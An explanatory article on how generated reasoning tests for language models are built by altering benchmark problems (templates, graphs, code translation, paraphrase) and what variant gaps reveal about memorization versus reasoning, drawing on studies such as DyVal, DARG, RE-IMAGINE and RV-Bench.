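# Generated Reasoning Tests: How They Are Built by Altering Problems, and Whether They Measure Reasoning or Pattern Matching

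## What a generated reasoning test is and what it is meant to reveal

A generated reasoning test is a set of problems, with correct answers, that a computer program, a template or an AI model produces, usually by altering existing problems. Researchers give these tests to large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The tests are meant to reveal whether a model reaches its correct answers by working through the steps a problem needs or by reproducing an answer, or a familiar pattern of solution, from its training text. Both methods can produce the same score on an ordinary exam, so researchers can agree on a model's score and still disagree about whether the model reasons.

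### From benchmark scores to claims about ability

Most testing of language models uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a fixed scoring method. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is an exact match between the model's final number and the answer key. A single question with its answer key is called an item.

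Nobody can observe mathematical reasoning directly, so inferring ability from a score needs justification. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability its users take it to measure. The concept comes from psychological testing, where personality can't be observed directly either. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but they want more clarity when readers extend the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

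### Why fixed question sets lost trust

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, OpenAI's set of 8,500 math problems written by people, 1,000 of which serve as the test. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) released 12,500 harder problems from high school competitions. Models of the time did poorly on both sets. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their results that a model would need about 10^16 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to solve 80% of GSM8K, more than 50,000 times as many as the largest model they tested. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) noted that by June 2024 the top models scored above 95%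 on GSM8K. Such a fast rise could reflect better reasoning, but it could also reflect exposure to the questions.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It is usually unintentional, because developers gather training text from the web, where benchmark designers publish their questions so that others can check the results. Many of the problems in the MATH benchmark were online before the benchmark existed, on a site that collects old competitions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, distinguish exact contamination, where the training data contain a test question word for word, from syntactic contamination, where they contain it with different punctuation, synonyms or an extra opening phrase. Some researchers doubt that a rephrased copy should count as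 contamination, since it is hard to tell whether a model that answers the question is remembering or reasoning.

Many developers keep their training data private, so outsiders usually have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the clearest demonstrations. The researchers cut off each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, after 60% of its text and had models continue it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with a strong record in mathematics, reproduced the missing text exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right final answer to about as many of the truncated problems. Reasoning alone cannot recover the exact wording of missing text, and the model completed no problems exactly in a set newer than the model itself. This is strong evidence that the older problems were in the model's training data,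 but it doesn't show how many of them the model could have solved otherwise.

A model can also be exposed to a test by training on similar problems. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that has seen three problems in the style of GSM8K with one that has seen 10,000. The next problem may require real multi-step work from the first model, while for the second it may be closer to a practiced routine, even if that exact problem is new. GSM8K comes with 7,500 practice problems that anyone may train on. Removing copies of the test items from the training data leaves such similar problems in place.

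A fixed set of questions can also become too easy. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and their scores differ by no more than statistical noise. It found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks it examined. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) classes GSM8K as a saturated legacy benchmark with little diagnostic use for the newest models. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), developers' reports on recent models often leave out MATH-500 and similar tests in favour of harder ones. If a benchmark was valid, saturation may simply mean that models have mastered the task. But a score of 97% on old, public questions is what one would expect from either mastery or long exposure to those questions.

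### What fresh items can and cannot repair

The direct remedy is to write new questions. Zhang and colleagues commissioned human writers to produce 1,205 problems matched to GSM8K in style and difficulty, and kept them private. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new set, while the leading models scored about the same. Producing the set was laborious, since the writers drafted 2,108 problems, other people solved each one independently, and many problems failed the checks. A set made this way also becomes less useful over time once its designers publish it.

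A generator is a program, template or model that produces new items and their answer keys with little effort. Some generators build problems from nothing. DyVal, an early system of this type, assembles problems of a chosen complexity in areas such as mathematics and logic. Others produce variants by altering an existing question, called a seed item. DARG, for example, extracts the structure of a benchmark problem's solution and changes it. A model cannot have stored the answer to a new question, but it may have stored a way of answering questions that look like it. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), which describes both systems, therefore concludes too quickly that these generated problems require genuine reasoning because memorization alone cannot solve them.

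Zhang and colleagues point out that generators which only swap numerical values cover a tiny part of the space of possible problems. Templates also don't seem to keep a benchmark useful for longer. In the sample of Akhtar and colleagues, the 14 templated benchmarks did not differ significantly in saturation from the 46 others. New numbers prevent a model from relying on memorized answers, but it can still rely on a memorized method unless the generator changes which method is correct. The generator also has to be able to make its problems harder, or the difficulty of the test stays fixed.

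### One problem and three kinds of edit

A small problem is enough to show the differences:

*Mira buys 3 boxes of 8 pencils and gives away 5. How many are left?*

A reasoning graph is a diagram of a solution in which the nodes are quantities or facts and the edges are the operations that link them. Here three nodes hold the numbers in the text: 3 boxes, 8 pencils per box and 5 pencils given away. Multiplication links the first two to a new node, 3 × 8 = 24 pencils. Subtraction links that node and the 5 pencils given away to the answer, 24 − 5 = 19.

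A surface edit changes a problem's names, numbers, wording or layout but not the steps needed to solve it. For example, in the edited problem Mira might buy 4 boxes of 7 pens and give away 6. The graph is still a multiplication followed by a subtraction, and the answer becomes 4 × 7 − 6 = 22.

A lengthening edit adds steps, branches or larger values to the graph. For example, the 3 boxes can become 1 red box and 2 blue ones, each with 8 pencils. The solver now has to add 1 + 2 = 3 before the two original steps. This variant is weak because the answer is still 19, so a model that merely remembers the original answer will get it right. Changing the numbers as well would avoid this.

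A condition edit is a small change to a problem's text that changes which steps are correct. Suppose Mira gives away 1 box instead of 5 pencils. Subtracting 1 from 24 is now a mistake, because the 1 counts boxes. The solver can instead compute 3 − 1 = 2 boxes and then 2 × 8 = 16 pencils. This takes two operations, as the original did, so extra steps can't explain a model's failure. The question also has to change from "How many are left?" to "How many pencils are left?", because the original wording could now refer to boxes, which would make 2 a fair answer.

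Some condition edits also test whether a model can tell if a stated fact matters. For example, adding that 2 of Mira's pencils are blunt leaves the answer at 19. A model that subtracts 2 has used the number only because it was in the problem.

### Three explanations of a correct answer

Suppose a model answers the original problem with 19. One explanation is that it recalled the answer because its training data included the problem, or a very similar one, along with the answer. In *A Ladder of Reasoning*, an article for Microsoft Research, Lawrence compares this to a student who reads the teacher's answer key before an exam.

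Another explanation is template matching, or applying a learned solution pattern without checking that it fits. A model may have seen hundreds of problems in which a character has boxes of things and gives some of the things away, and learned to multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third. It can then solve the problem about Mira's pencils this way without having seen it before.

The remaining explanation is that the model follows a general procedure. It works out what each quantity refers to, chooses operations that suit those quantities, and carries them out in order. Nwadike and colleagues similarly distinguish between memorization, comprehension and reasoning. They use "comprehension" to mean prediction from learned associations, which covers more than template matching. They define reasoning as a search in which the choice of the next step and the decision to stop both depend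 on intermediate results. Other researchers define reasoning differently.

All three explanations predict 19 on the seed item. On the variants they come apart:

| Explanation | Surface edit (correct: 22) | Lengthening edit (correct: 19) | Condition edit (correct: 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the item | Wrong, perhaps 19 | Right by luck, because the old answer still holds | Wrong, perhaps 19 |
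| Template matching | Right | Often wrong, for example 2 × 8 − 5 = 11 | Wrong, probably 24 − 1 = 23 |
| General procedure | Right | Right, with more slips as steps accumulate | Right |

These are tendencies, because even a general procedure can produce errors. *RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard, that a true reasoning model's performance should not vary at all when a generator changes values or adds irrelevant information. But a person who understands Mira's problem perfectly will still make more errors with 37 boxes of 89 pencils, so the standard is fair only if the new numbers are about as easy to handle as the old ones.

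### Why one kind of edit is not enough

The usual summary of such a test is the variant gap, which is accuracy on seed items minus accuracy on their variants. If a model solves 90 of 100 seed items and 80 of their 100 variants, the gap is 10 percentage points. This number alone does not establish how the model solves the problems. A gap on surface edits suggests recall, but the absence of one is consistent with both template matching and a general procedure. A gap on lengthening edits is even less specific, because it can appear without recall or template matching. If a model performs each step correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will solve about 96% of two-step problems but only about 82% of ten-step problems.

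The scores are more informative in combination. If a model solves 95% of its seed items, 94% of their surface edits and 60% of their condition edits, recall cannot explain the 94%, because the stored answers would be wrong. Template matching can explain both the 94% and the 60%. But the model might instead have a general procedure and do worse on the condition edits because the altered sentences are awkward to read or some of the new answer keys are mistaken. The model's errors help distinguish these explanations. If most errors on Mira's problem and others like it come from applying the old steps to the new number, which gives 23 in Mira's case, template matching becomes much more likely. Errors that are scattered, unrelated numbers would suggest another cause.

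These explanations are not mutually exclusive. A model may recall one item, match a template on the next and work through a third, and its score averages over all of them. Zhang and colleagues found that even the models with the clearest signs of overfitting to GSM8K could solve new problems; one of them, Phi-2, still solved more than half. Familiarity can also matter in ways that the table leaves out. *MemoReason* (2026) paired questions about real facts with structurally identical questions about invented ones. Accuracy fell by up to 15.7% on the invented versions, but the models' wrong answers were rarely the real-world answers that simple recall would have produced. The models may apply the same procedure less reliably to unfamiliar material, but the cause has not been established.

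Success on a condition edit is also ambiguous. A model that answers 16 may have a general procedure, or it may have a second template for stories in which someone gives away whole boxes. Testing more kinds of edit, and combining them, makes the second explanation less plausible. A problem with ten independent features, each of which can take two forms, has 1,024 versions, and a model that used a separate template for each version would need to have learned nearly all of them in training.

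## Finding the reasoning structure of a problem

The edits to Mira's problem were easy because its reasoning graph has only two operations, and anyone who reads the problem can draw it. Benchmarks provide a question and an answer, sometimes with a worked solution in prose, but no graph. Before a generator can alter a problem and compute the new answer, someone has to work out which numbers can vary, which operations link them, and which combinations of values make sense. A person can do this by hand, a program can start from a random graph and write a problem to fit it, or a language model can extract the structure of an existing problem as a graph or code. The method affects how many problems a test can include and what kinds of errors get into its answer keys.

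### Templates written by hand

A template is a problem in which variables replace some of the numbers or words. For Mira's problem it could be:

*Mira buys b boxes of p pencils and gives away g pencils. How many pencils are left?*

The answer is b × p − g. With b = 3, p = 8 and g = 5, the template reproduces the seed item and its answer, 19. The test designer then chooses a range for each variable. Suppose b can be any whole number from 2 to 9, p from 2 to 12, and g from 1 to 20. That makes 8 × 11 × 20 = 1,760 combinations, but 199 are unusable because the answer is zero or negative. With 2 boxes of 3 pencils and 9 pencils given away, for example, the formula gives −3. Requiring g < b × p leaves 1,561 problems whose answer is a positive whole number. A short program can draw the three numbers at random and redraw them if they don't meet this condition.

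Division needs a stricter condition, because if Mira shares the remaining pencils equally among f friends, b × p − g must also be a multiple of f. The 19 pencils in the seed item can't be shared equally among any group of 2 to 18 friends. Choosing the answer first and working backwards is easier. If 4 friends are to get 5 pencils each from 3 boxes of 8, Mira has to give away 24 − 20 = 4 beforehand.

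Some problems have many correct answers, such as a request for five different whole numbers that add up to 100. For these, a test's author can write a function that checks an answer instead of one that computes it. *MathConstruct* (2025) defines each problem as a symbolic statement, the values that fill it in, and a function that returns 1 if a proposed answer meets the constraints and 0 if it doesn't. All variations of a problem share the statement and the function and differ only in the values.

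Handwritten templates give the author full control, and their errors are usually easy to find because a person can read the whole rule. But writing them is laborious, which Xu and colleagues point out limited GSM-Symbolic, a well-known set of GSM8K variants, to 100 templates. A test can also have many items and still be narrow, as with the 1,561 problems about Mira, which all need the same two steps.

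### Templates written by a model

Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Functional Abstractions*, had a language model write the templates. The model received competition problems with worked solutions and turned each into a program with three main functions, which draw the values, write the question and compute the answer. In one problem, the task is to find the smallest possible sum of two positive whole numbers whose greatest common divisor is 6 and whose least common multiple is 126. (The answer is 60, from 18 and 42.) The 6 and the 126 can be changed, but the divisor must always divide the multiple, so replacing the 6 with a 4 would leave the problem with no solution. The model has to identify such conditions itself.

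Models often fail at this, so the method generates many candidate programs for each problem, for example 50, and discards those that fail any of five automatic tests. A program must contain the required functions and run without errors. Different draws must produce different values, and the same values must produce the same answer. The program must also reproduce the seed item and its answer when given the seed item's values. Khan and colleagues also trained a model on its own successful programs. Between the first and fifth rounds of training, the share of programs that passed all the tests rose from 66% to 79% for the hardest level of the MATH benchmark.

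A program can pass these tests and still be wrong, because only one of the five tests compares an answer with an outside key, and only for the seed item. Khan and colleagues print a program that simplifies quotients such as (9 × 10^8) ÷ (3 × 10^3). It correctly returns 300,000 for the seed item, but it draws each exponent at random from 1 to 10 and cuts off everything after the decimal point in its answer. In 45% of draws the first exponent is smaller than the second, so the true answer lies between 0 and 1, but the answer key is 0. Another printed program, for a precalculus problem, computes nothing. Its answer function returns the two numbers that the program drew at random, and it passes because the values stored for the seed item are the seed item's answer.

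In *RePro*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often such errors reach the finished test. They ran VarBench, an earlier system that also picks out a problem's numbers and produces solution code, and judged 95.1% of its answer keys correct for GSM8K but 87.4% for MATH, so a flawless solver would score about 87% on the MATH variants. VarBench also produced variants for only 59% of the MATH problems.

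### Graphs built from nothing

A generator that begins with a graph has nothing to extract. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DyVal*, describe a generator of this kind for a task T with the formula

A_T = F(G(C))

which is easiest to read from the inside out. C is a set of constraints. Some of them keep the problem legal, for example by ruling out division by zero, and others fix its complexity, such as the number of levels in the graph. G is the algorithm that builds a random graph within those constraints. F is the description function, which turns the graph into English sentences and adds a question.

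In one published example, the final node is a subtraction, with an addition on one branch below it and a square root on the other. The starting values are 9, 3 and 4. The program works upwards from these values, computing 9 + 3 = 12, √4 = 2, and 12 − 2 = 10. The answer needs no outside check because the program computed it from the same graph that F describes.

DyVal uses two types of graph. In a tree, each result feeds into one later step, and all the branches meet in a single final node, which suits arithmetic and logic. A general directed acyclic graph is looser. Its links have a direction and never lead back to where they started, but a node can have several links coming in and several going out. The program makes these graphs by creating unconnected nodes and then giving each a random number of links. Zhu and colleagues built seven tasks:

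| Task | Structure | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Tree of numbers and operations | What is the value of the final node? |
| Linear equations | Two equations, with a tree that supplies a coefficient | What are x and y? |
| Boolean logic | Tree of true and false values joined by AND, OR and NOT | Is the final node true? |
| Deductive logic | Tree of premises and if–then rules | Is the conclusion true, false or undetermined? |
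| Abductive logic | Tree of premises and if–then rules | Given the conclusion, what is the value of a premise? |
| Reachability | General graph | Does a path lead from one node to another? |
| Maximum-sum path | General graph with a number on each node | Which path between two nodes has the largest total? |

The number of possible problems depends heavily on the size of the graph. If a tree has m operation nodes and s starting values, with k possible operations and n possible values, there are k^m × n^s different trees. Zhu and colleagues use k = 6 and n = 10 as an example. A tree with four levels and two branches per node has 7 operations and 8 starting values, which makes 6^7 × 10^8, or about 28 trillion trees. But their easiest arithmetic problems have only one operation and two starting values, which makes 6 × 10^2, or 600 trees. A test of 500 such problems would contain about 200 identical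 pairs unless the program removed duplicates.

The main weakness of this approach is the text. In DyVal's style, Mira's problem would read roughly as follows:

*The value of aaa is 3. The value of aab is 8. aac gets its value by multiplying together aaa and aab. The value of aad is 5. aae gets its value by subtracting aad from aac. Compute the result of aae.*

This is awkward and removes part of the task. To solve the original, a reader has to realise that multiplying boxes by pencils per box gives the number of pencils. Here the text states every operation, so the problem tests only whether a model can carry out the steps it is given. The condition edit in which Mira gives away a box instead of pencils has no equivalent, because the nodes have no units. There is also no seed item and so no variant gap, which means researchers can only compare scores across levels of complexity. Zhu and colleagues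 did this and found that accuracy mostly fell as the graphs grew.

Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-4 rewrite the problems as stories. It turned the example with 9, 3 and 4 into one about a warehouse that holds 9 crates, with an extra area for 3 more. The manager buys 4 stackable crates that take up the space of 2 ordinary ones, and the solver must find the warehouse's new total capacity. The story states the result of the square root, so the solver no longer has to calculate it. The intended answer is 10, but storing crates in a warehouse doesn't reduce its capacity, so 12 is at least as reasonable. They considered such stories too hard to verify and left them for future work.

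### Graphs extracted by a language model

Zhang, Chen and Yang (2024), in *DARG*, criticise DyVal's text as rigid and start from existing benchmark problems instead. For GSM8K, the procedure has six steps:

1. **Extraction.** GPT-4 Turbo receives a problem, its worked solution and an example of the format, and lists the equations with the role of each number. For Mira's problem, it would mark 3, 8 and 5 as initial values, 24 as intermediate and 19 as final.
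2. **Recomputing the answer.** An ordinary program computes the answer from the graph and compares it with the benchmark's answer key.
3. **Retrying.** If the two differ, the model extracts the graph again at a high temperature, a setting that makes its output more varied. This repeats until the answers match.
4. **Alteration.** A rule-based program changes the graph and computes the new answer. It might replace the 8 pencils per box with 6 + 3 = 9, so that the remaining steps become 3 × 9 = 27 and 27 − 5 = 22.
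5. **Writing the text.** GPT-4 Turbo receives the new equations, along with examples of original problems and their graphs, and writes a problem in a similar style.
6. **Checking the text.** A model that can run code solves the new problem by writing a Python program. If the result isn't 22, GPT-4 Turbo gets the text, the code and the result, and revises the text. This also repeats until the answers match.

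The last step catches a common mistake. Suppose the draft says that each box holds 6 black pencils and 3 red ones, and that Mira buys 3 boxes and gives away 5 red pencils, but then asks how many red pencils are left. The code returns 3 × 3 − 5 = 4, and the draft goes back for revision.

Because the model sees the worked solution, extraction is closer to transcription than to problem solving, but Zhang, Chen and Yang report that GPT-4 Turbo couldn't produce reasonable graphs for many arithmetic problems in one attempt, even when it had a chance to correct itself. Extraction would be harder with a benchmark that gives only final answers. Other kinds of problem need their own definitions of nodes and edges. In a task about following walking directions, for example, each node is a movement and the edges give the order.

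The check on the text may also bias the selection of problems. If the checking model misreads a clear problem, that problem is sent back for revision as if it were faulty, and the revised version will be one that the checker can solve. If the same model or a closely related one is later tested, the test will lack some of the wordings that are most difficult for it. The method was affordable even in 2024, when the whole study cost about $1,000, but it relied on closed commercial models. Zhang, Chen and Yang did not test whether open models could do the same work.

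### Problems translated into code

A short program can represent the same structure as a graph. In Python, a widely used programming language, Mira's problem becomes:

```python
boxes = 3
pencils_per_box = 8
given_away = 5
total = boxes * pencils_per_box
left = total - given_away
```

The variables are the nodes, and the lines that compute one variable from others are the edges. Changing the first line to `boxes = 4` and running the program makes `left` 27. RE-IMAGINE, by Xu and colleagues, builds on this idea. It translates a problem into code, alters its computational graph, expresses the change in English, and runs the altered code to get the new answer.

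For GSM8K, they began with 970 problems for which another model, Mixtral-8x7B, had already written Python solutions. They kept a problem only if its code returned the benchmark's answer and the fixed numbers in the code matched those in the question, apart from common knowledge such as the 12 months in a year.

Comparing the numbers in the program with those in the question catches errors that checking the answer alone would miss. Suppose Tom has 10 marbles, gives away half, and wants to know how many he has left. The program `10 - 5` returns the right answer, but if the 10 were changed to 16, it would return 11 instead of 8. The comparison rules out this program because the question contains no 5.

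When an alteration changes only values, RE-IMAGINE puts the new numbers into the original sentences, so the text keeps its human wording. For other alterations, GPT-4o writes a sentence describing the change. In a second request, GPT-4o translates the altered problem back into code, and the result must match the new answer key. This check is only partly independent because GPT-4o receives the original program with instructions to update it, so a mistake in that program can remain in both versions.

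Code can express more than simple arithmetic, including if-then-else rules, and benchmarks that already consist of programs need no translation. But each new benchmark needs some adaptation, and the filters discard problems, probably not at random, since models tend to write incorrect code for harder questions. A test built from the remaining problems may therefore be easier than the original benchmark.

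### A wrong graph that gives the right answer

DARG and RE-IMAGINE both accept a structure partly because it reproduces the answer to the seed item. This doesn't guarantee that the structure is right. Consider the following problem:

*Sam buys 2 bags of 2 apples. How many apples does he have?*

The correct graph multiplies the number of bags by the number of apples in each. A careless extraction might add the two numbers instead:

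| Graph | 2 bags of 2 apples | 3 bags of 2 apples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: bags × apples per bag | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Wrong: bags + apples per bag | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 2 = 5 |

Both graphs give 4, so the answer check accepts either. RE-IMAGINE's comparison of numbers doesn't catch the wrong graph either, because the question and both programs contain two 2s. When the generator changes the number of bags to 3, the wrong graph produces an answer key of 5. A model that correctly answers 6 then loses the point, and one that mistakenly adds the numbers gets it. The resulting variant gap would make a model that understood the problem look as if it hadn't.

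The effect of this error depends on how the generator writes the new text. If it only replaces the number in the original sentence, as RE-IMAGINE does for changes of value, no later automatic step checks the question against the wrong key. DARG writes a new text from the equation 3 + 2 = 5. If that text still describes 3 bags of 2 apples, the code returns 6 instead of 5, and the text goes back for revision. The revised problem might give Sam 3 red apples and 2 green ones. This item would be sound and its answer key correct, but it would require addition where the original required multiplication, so anyone who took it for a surface edit would misread the comparison with the original.

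Such coincidences are rare for addition and multiplication. The equation a + b = a × b can be rewritten as (a − 1)(b − 1) = 1, and its only solution in positive whole numbers is a = b = 2. But there are many coincidences between other operations. For example, multiplying by 1 gives the same result as dividing by 1, and subtracting 5 from 10 gives the same result as halving 10. School problems use many small numbers that make these matches possible.

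Retrying until the answers match makes the errors more common among accepted graphs for hard problems than for easy ones. Suppose each attempt at an easy problem has a 60% chance of producing a correct graph and a 2% chance of producing a wrong graph with the right answer, and all other attempts fail the check. Then about 3% of accepted graphs (2 in 62) are wrong. If the chance of a correct graph falls to 10% for a hard problem and the 2% stays the same, about 17% of accepted graphs (2 in 12) are wrong. The program can't separate the wrong graphs from the correct ones, because every accepted graph has passed the same check.

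Testing the graph with a second set of values can catch such errors. With 3 bags of 2 apples, the correct answer is 6, but the wrong graph gives 5. The same test would catch the program that subtracts 5 marbles and, with suitable exponents, the one that cuts off decimals. However, a person or another solver must find the second answer without using the graph. Two graphs can also differ and both be correct. If Mira gives away one of her 3 boxes of 8 pencils, both (3 − 1) × 8 and 3 × 8 − 1 × 8 give the number of pencils left, and both formulas work for any values. The first has two operations and the second has three, so a problem's number of steps depends partly on which graph the model extracted.

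Zhou and colleagues avoid extracting the seed item's graph. In RePro, a language model rewrites the problem without solving it, and another model translates the new text into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A third model searches for a proof of the answer, and Lean verifies it. The answer key comes from the new text, so a wrong graph of the seed item can't affect it. But the proof covers only the formal statement. If the translator turned 3 bags of 2 apples into 3 + 2, there would be a valid proof that the answer is 5. To prevent this, a language model compares the text with the formal statement three times, and RePro keeps the item only if the model approves it each time. Repeating the comparison adds little, because the model runs at temperature zero, where repeated answers are nearly identical. Still, people who audited 2,400 items from RePro and three older methods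 agreed with all of the automatic verdicts.

This reliability reduces coverage. RePro produced variants for 88% of the GSM8K problems and 59% of the MATH problems it tried, and very few for harder competition problems, because the proving model often found no proof. Researchers also have less control over the edits. The rewriting model can change the numbers, the conditions and the story at the same time, so researchers can't tell which change caused a drop in accuracy.

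## Changing names, numbers and wording while keeping the steps

A solver with a general procedure should do about equally well on Mira's problem and on any surface edit of it. The comparison is fair only if the edit doesn't affect difficulty in other ways, but in practice it usually does. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, new names and wording change the pieces of text a model processes, and a scrambled layout requires the solver to unscramble it.

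### Names and number formats

Replacing "Mira" with "Tomasz" in a problem changes the model's input but not the mathematics. Text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, before a language model processes it, and a common name may be a single token while a rare one is several. Even smaller changes can cause errors. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making harmless edits, records multiple-choice science questions that a model got right until someone doubled a space, made a typo or swapped a word for one that people often confuse with it. These examples were selected, so they show that such failures occur but not how often.

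Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, measured how often three small open models solved a GSM8K problem but failed a variant of it, which they counted as an answer flip. They made 677 pairs of originals and variants. In 341 pairs they replaced the characters' names, and in the other 336 they changed only the format of the numbers, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars" or from "60%" to "60 percent". They ran the models at temperature zero.

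| Model | Flips, new names | Flips, new number format | Flips, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

These rates are not variant gaps, because Han and colleagues did not count flips from wrong to right or report accuracy on the original problems. Only Mistral's rate, 63.1%, is high enough to guarantee that accuracy fell. The model must have solved at least 63.1% of the originals and at most 36.9% of the variants, a gap of at least 26 points. The other rates are all below 50%, so flips from wrong to right could in principle cancel them out.

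The researchers also used activation patching to look for the cause of the flips inside the models. A model processes text in a series of layers, and patching copies a layer's internal values from the run on the original problem into the run on the variant. If the right answer returns, the failure depends on something in that layer. Patching repaired 43 of 60 flips in Llama-3-8B, 3 of 60 in Mistral-7B and none of 60 in Qwen2.5-7B, so the same error can have different internal causes in different models.

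### New numbers

New numbers are a stronger test of recall than new names because they usually change the answer. In an early large experiment, *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, M B and colleagues, 2024) rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH by hand as programs that draw new values and compute the answer. Each program generated three new versions of its problem, and a model got credit only if it solved the original and all three. The paper calls the relative fall in accuracy the "reasoning gap" and proposes that a gap of 0 means true reasoning and a gap of 100 means full memorization.

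GPT-4 solved 25.98% of the original problems and 10.82% under the stricter rule, so its reasoning gap was (25.98 − 10.82) ÷ 25.98, or 58.35%. This was the smallest gap among the models tested, and the largest was 80.31%. GPT-4 lost only about 15 percentage points, but the relative figure is much higher because its starting score was low. The all-or-nothing rule enlarges both figures. The prompts also didn't ask for step-by-step solutions, and Srivastava and colleagues expected better prompting to shrink the gap. But 239 of the 541 problems that GPT-4 kept had nothing to vary, so their "new" versions were identical to the originals, which made the gap look smaller. Without them, GPT-4 kept 302 of the 1,060 problems it had originally solved, a gap of about 72%.

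Some of the programs changed more than the numbers. They occasionally drew values with ten or more digits, which few models could handle without a calculator. In another problem, the first of two spinners has "four equal sections" labelled 2, 3, 4 and 5. The published program can add labels to this spinner without changing the word "four". GPT-4 answered "NO SOLUTION" to all three new versions, which Srivastava and colleagues took as a sign that its correct answer to the original was spurious. But if those versions listed too many labels, "NO SOLUTION" was a sensible answer.

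Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, used much smaller numbers. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers gave GPT-4 four variations of the problem, 60 times each. When Alice had 4 sisters and 1 brother, it almost never gave the correct answer, 5, even though adding the two numbers would have produced it. When she had 4 brothers and 1 sister, it was right nearly every time. To rule out simpler causes, they also asked other questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are. Models could handle these, so basic arithmetic and family vocabulary were not the obstacle.

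The variations also differed in wording. The one GPT-4 failed mentions sisters before brothers, while the one it solved mentions brothers first. The singular noun also changes, from "brother" to "sister". Something irrelevant clearly affected the answers, but we can't tell from these four variations alone whether it was the numbers, the order or the grammar. Nezhurina and colleagues did not conclude that the models lacked reasoning altogether. Correct answers usually came with correct reasoning, but the models produced such reasoning far more often for some variations than for others. *OpenThoughts* (2025) later found that reasoning models trained on the outputs of other models did much better than standard ones on problems of this type, but their performance still fluctuated strongly across variations.

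Larger numbers can also make a problem harder. *MathConstruct* includes an experiment with 24 versions of each of ten problems, from trivially small to impractically large. The model Flash-Thinking solved nearly all the smallest versions and struggled with the large ones. A generator that draws values from too wide a range can therefore produce a gap in scores through size alone, even when every version follows the same template.

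Hong, Wu and colleagues tried to prevent this in *Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, a paper from the AAAI 2026 conference. Their test, RV-Bench, consists of 230 programs, half from MATH problems and half from programming exercises that they rewrote as mathematics. Each program produced five variants, for a total of 1,150, and the researchers adjusted the difficulty by hand. Even so, the difficulty changed in one published example. The original asks for the cosine of an angle in a right triangle with legs of 10 and 24, so the hypotenuse is exactly 26 and the answer is 5/13. In one variant, the legs are 16 and 10, so the hypotenuse is √356, about 18.87, and the solver has to round the answer to 0.85. However, the researchers found no significant increase in calculation errors between the originals and the variants.

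All 33 models tested in RV-Bench did worse on the variants. In the MATH half, the drops ranged from 4.5 to 15.1 percentage points and were generally smaller for stronger models. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 100% to 92.5%, o3-mini from 97.4% to 92.5%, GPT-4o from 83.5% to 76.7%, and the small Llama-3.1-8B from 57.4% to 46.4%. No model lost more than about 37% of its original score, compared with losses of 58% to 80% in functional MATH. The losses were smaller partly because RV-Bench averages over the variants, whereas functional MATH requires a model to solve all of them.

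A few questions can also account for most of an average gap. Hong and colleagues counted the questions for which a model solved the original but at most one of its five variants. o3-mini had 7 such questions out of 115. If it solved one variant of each, it lost the equivalent of 7 × 0.8 = 5.6 questions, or 4.87 points, which is exactly its total gap. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o each had 7 such questions too. If all three models failed on the same seven, a faulty program or awkward values would be a more likely explanation than a general weakness in reasoning.

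### Paraphrases

Paraphrasing a problem tests whether a model's success depends on the exact wording. The numbers and the answer stay the same, so a model that has memorized the answer may still get it right. The main risk of paraphrasing is slightly changing the problem's meaning.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase questions from four benchmarks. They discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original and used two automatic checks to remove those that changed its meaning. People reviewed about 1,250 pairs of original and paraphrased questions and agreed that 92% to 98% were equivalent, depending on the benchmark.

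On GSM8K, each of the 13 models had an average accuracy across all wordings that was 3.3 to 6.4 points below its accuracy on the original. Faulty paraphrases could account for part of this gap. When Faghih and colleagues instead scored each model's most common answer across a question's wordings, which reduces the influence of a single bad paraphrase, the change was less than 2.5 points for 12 of the 13.

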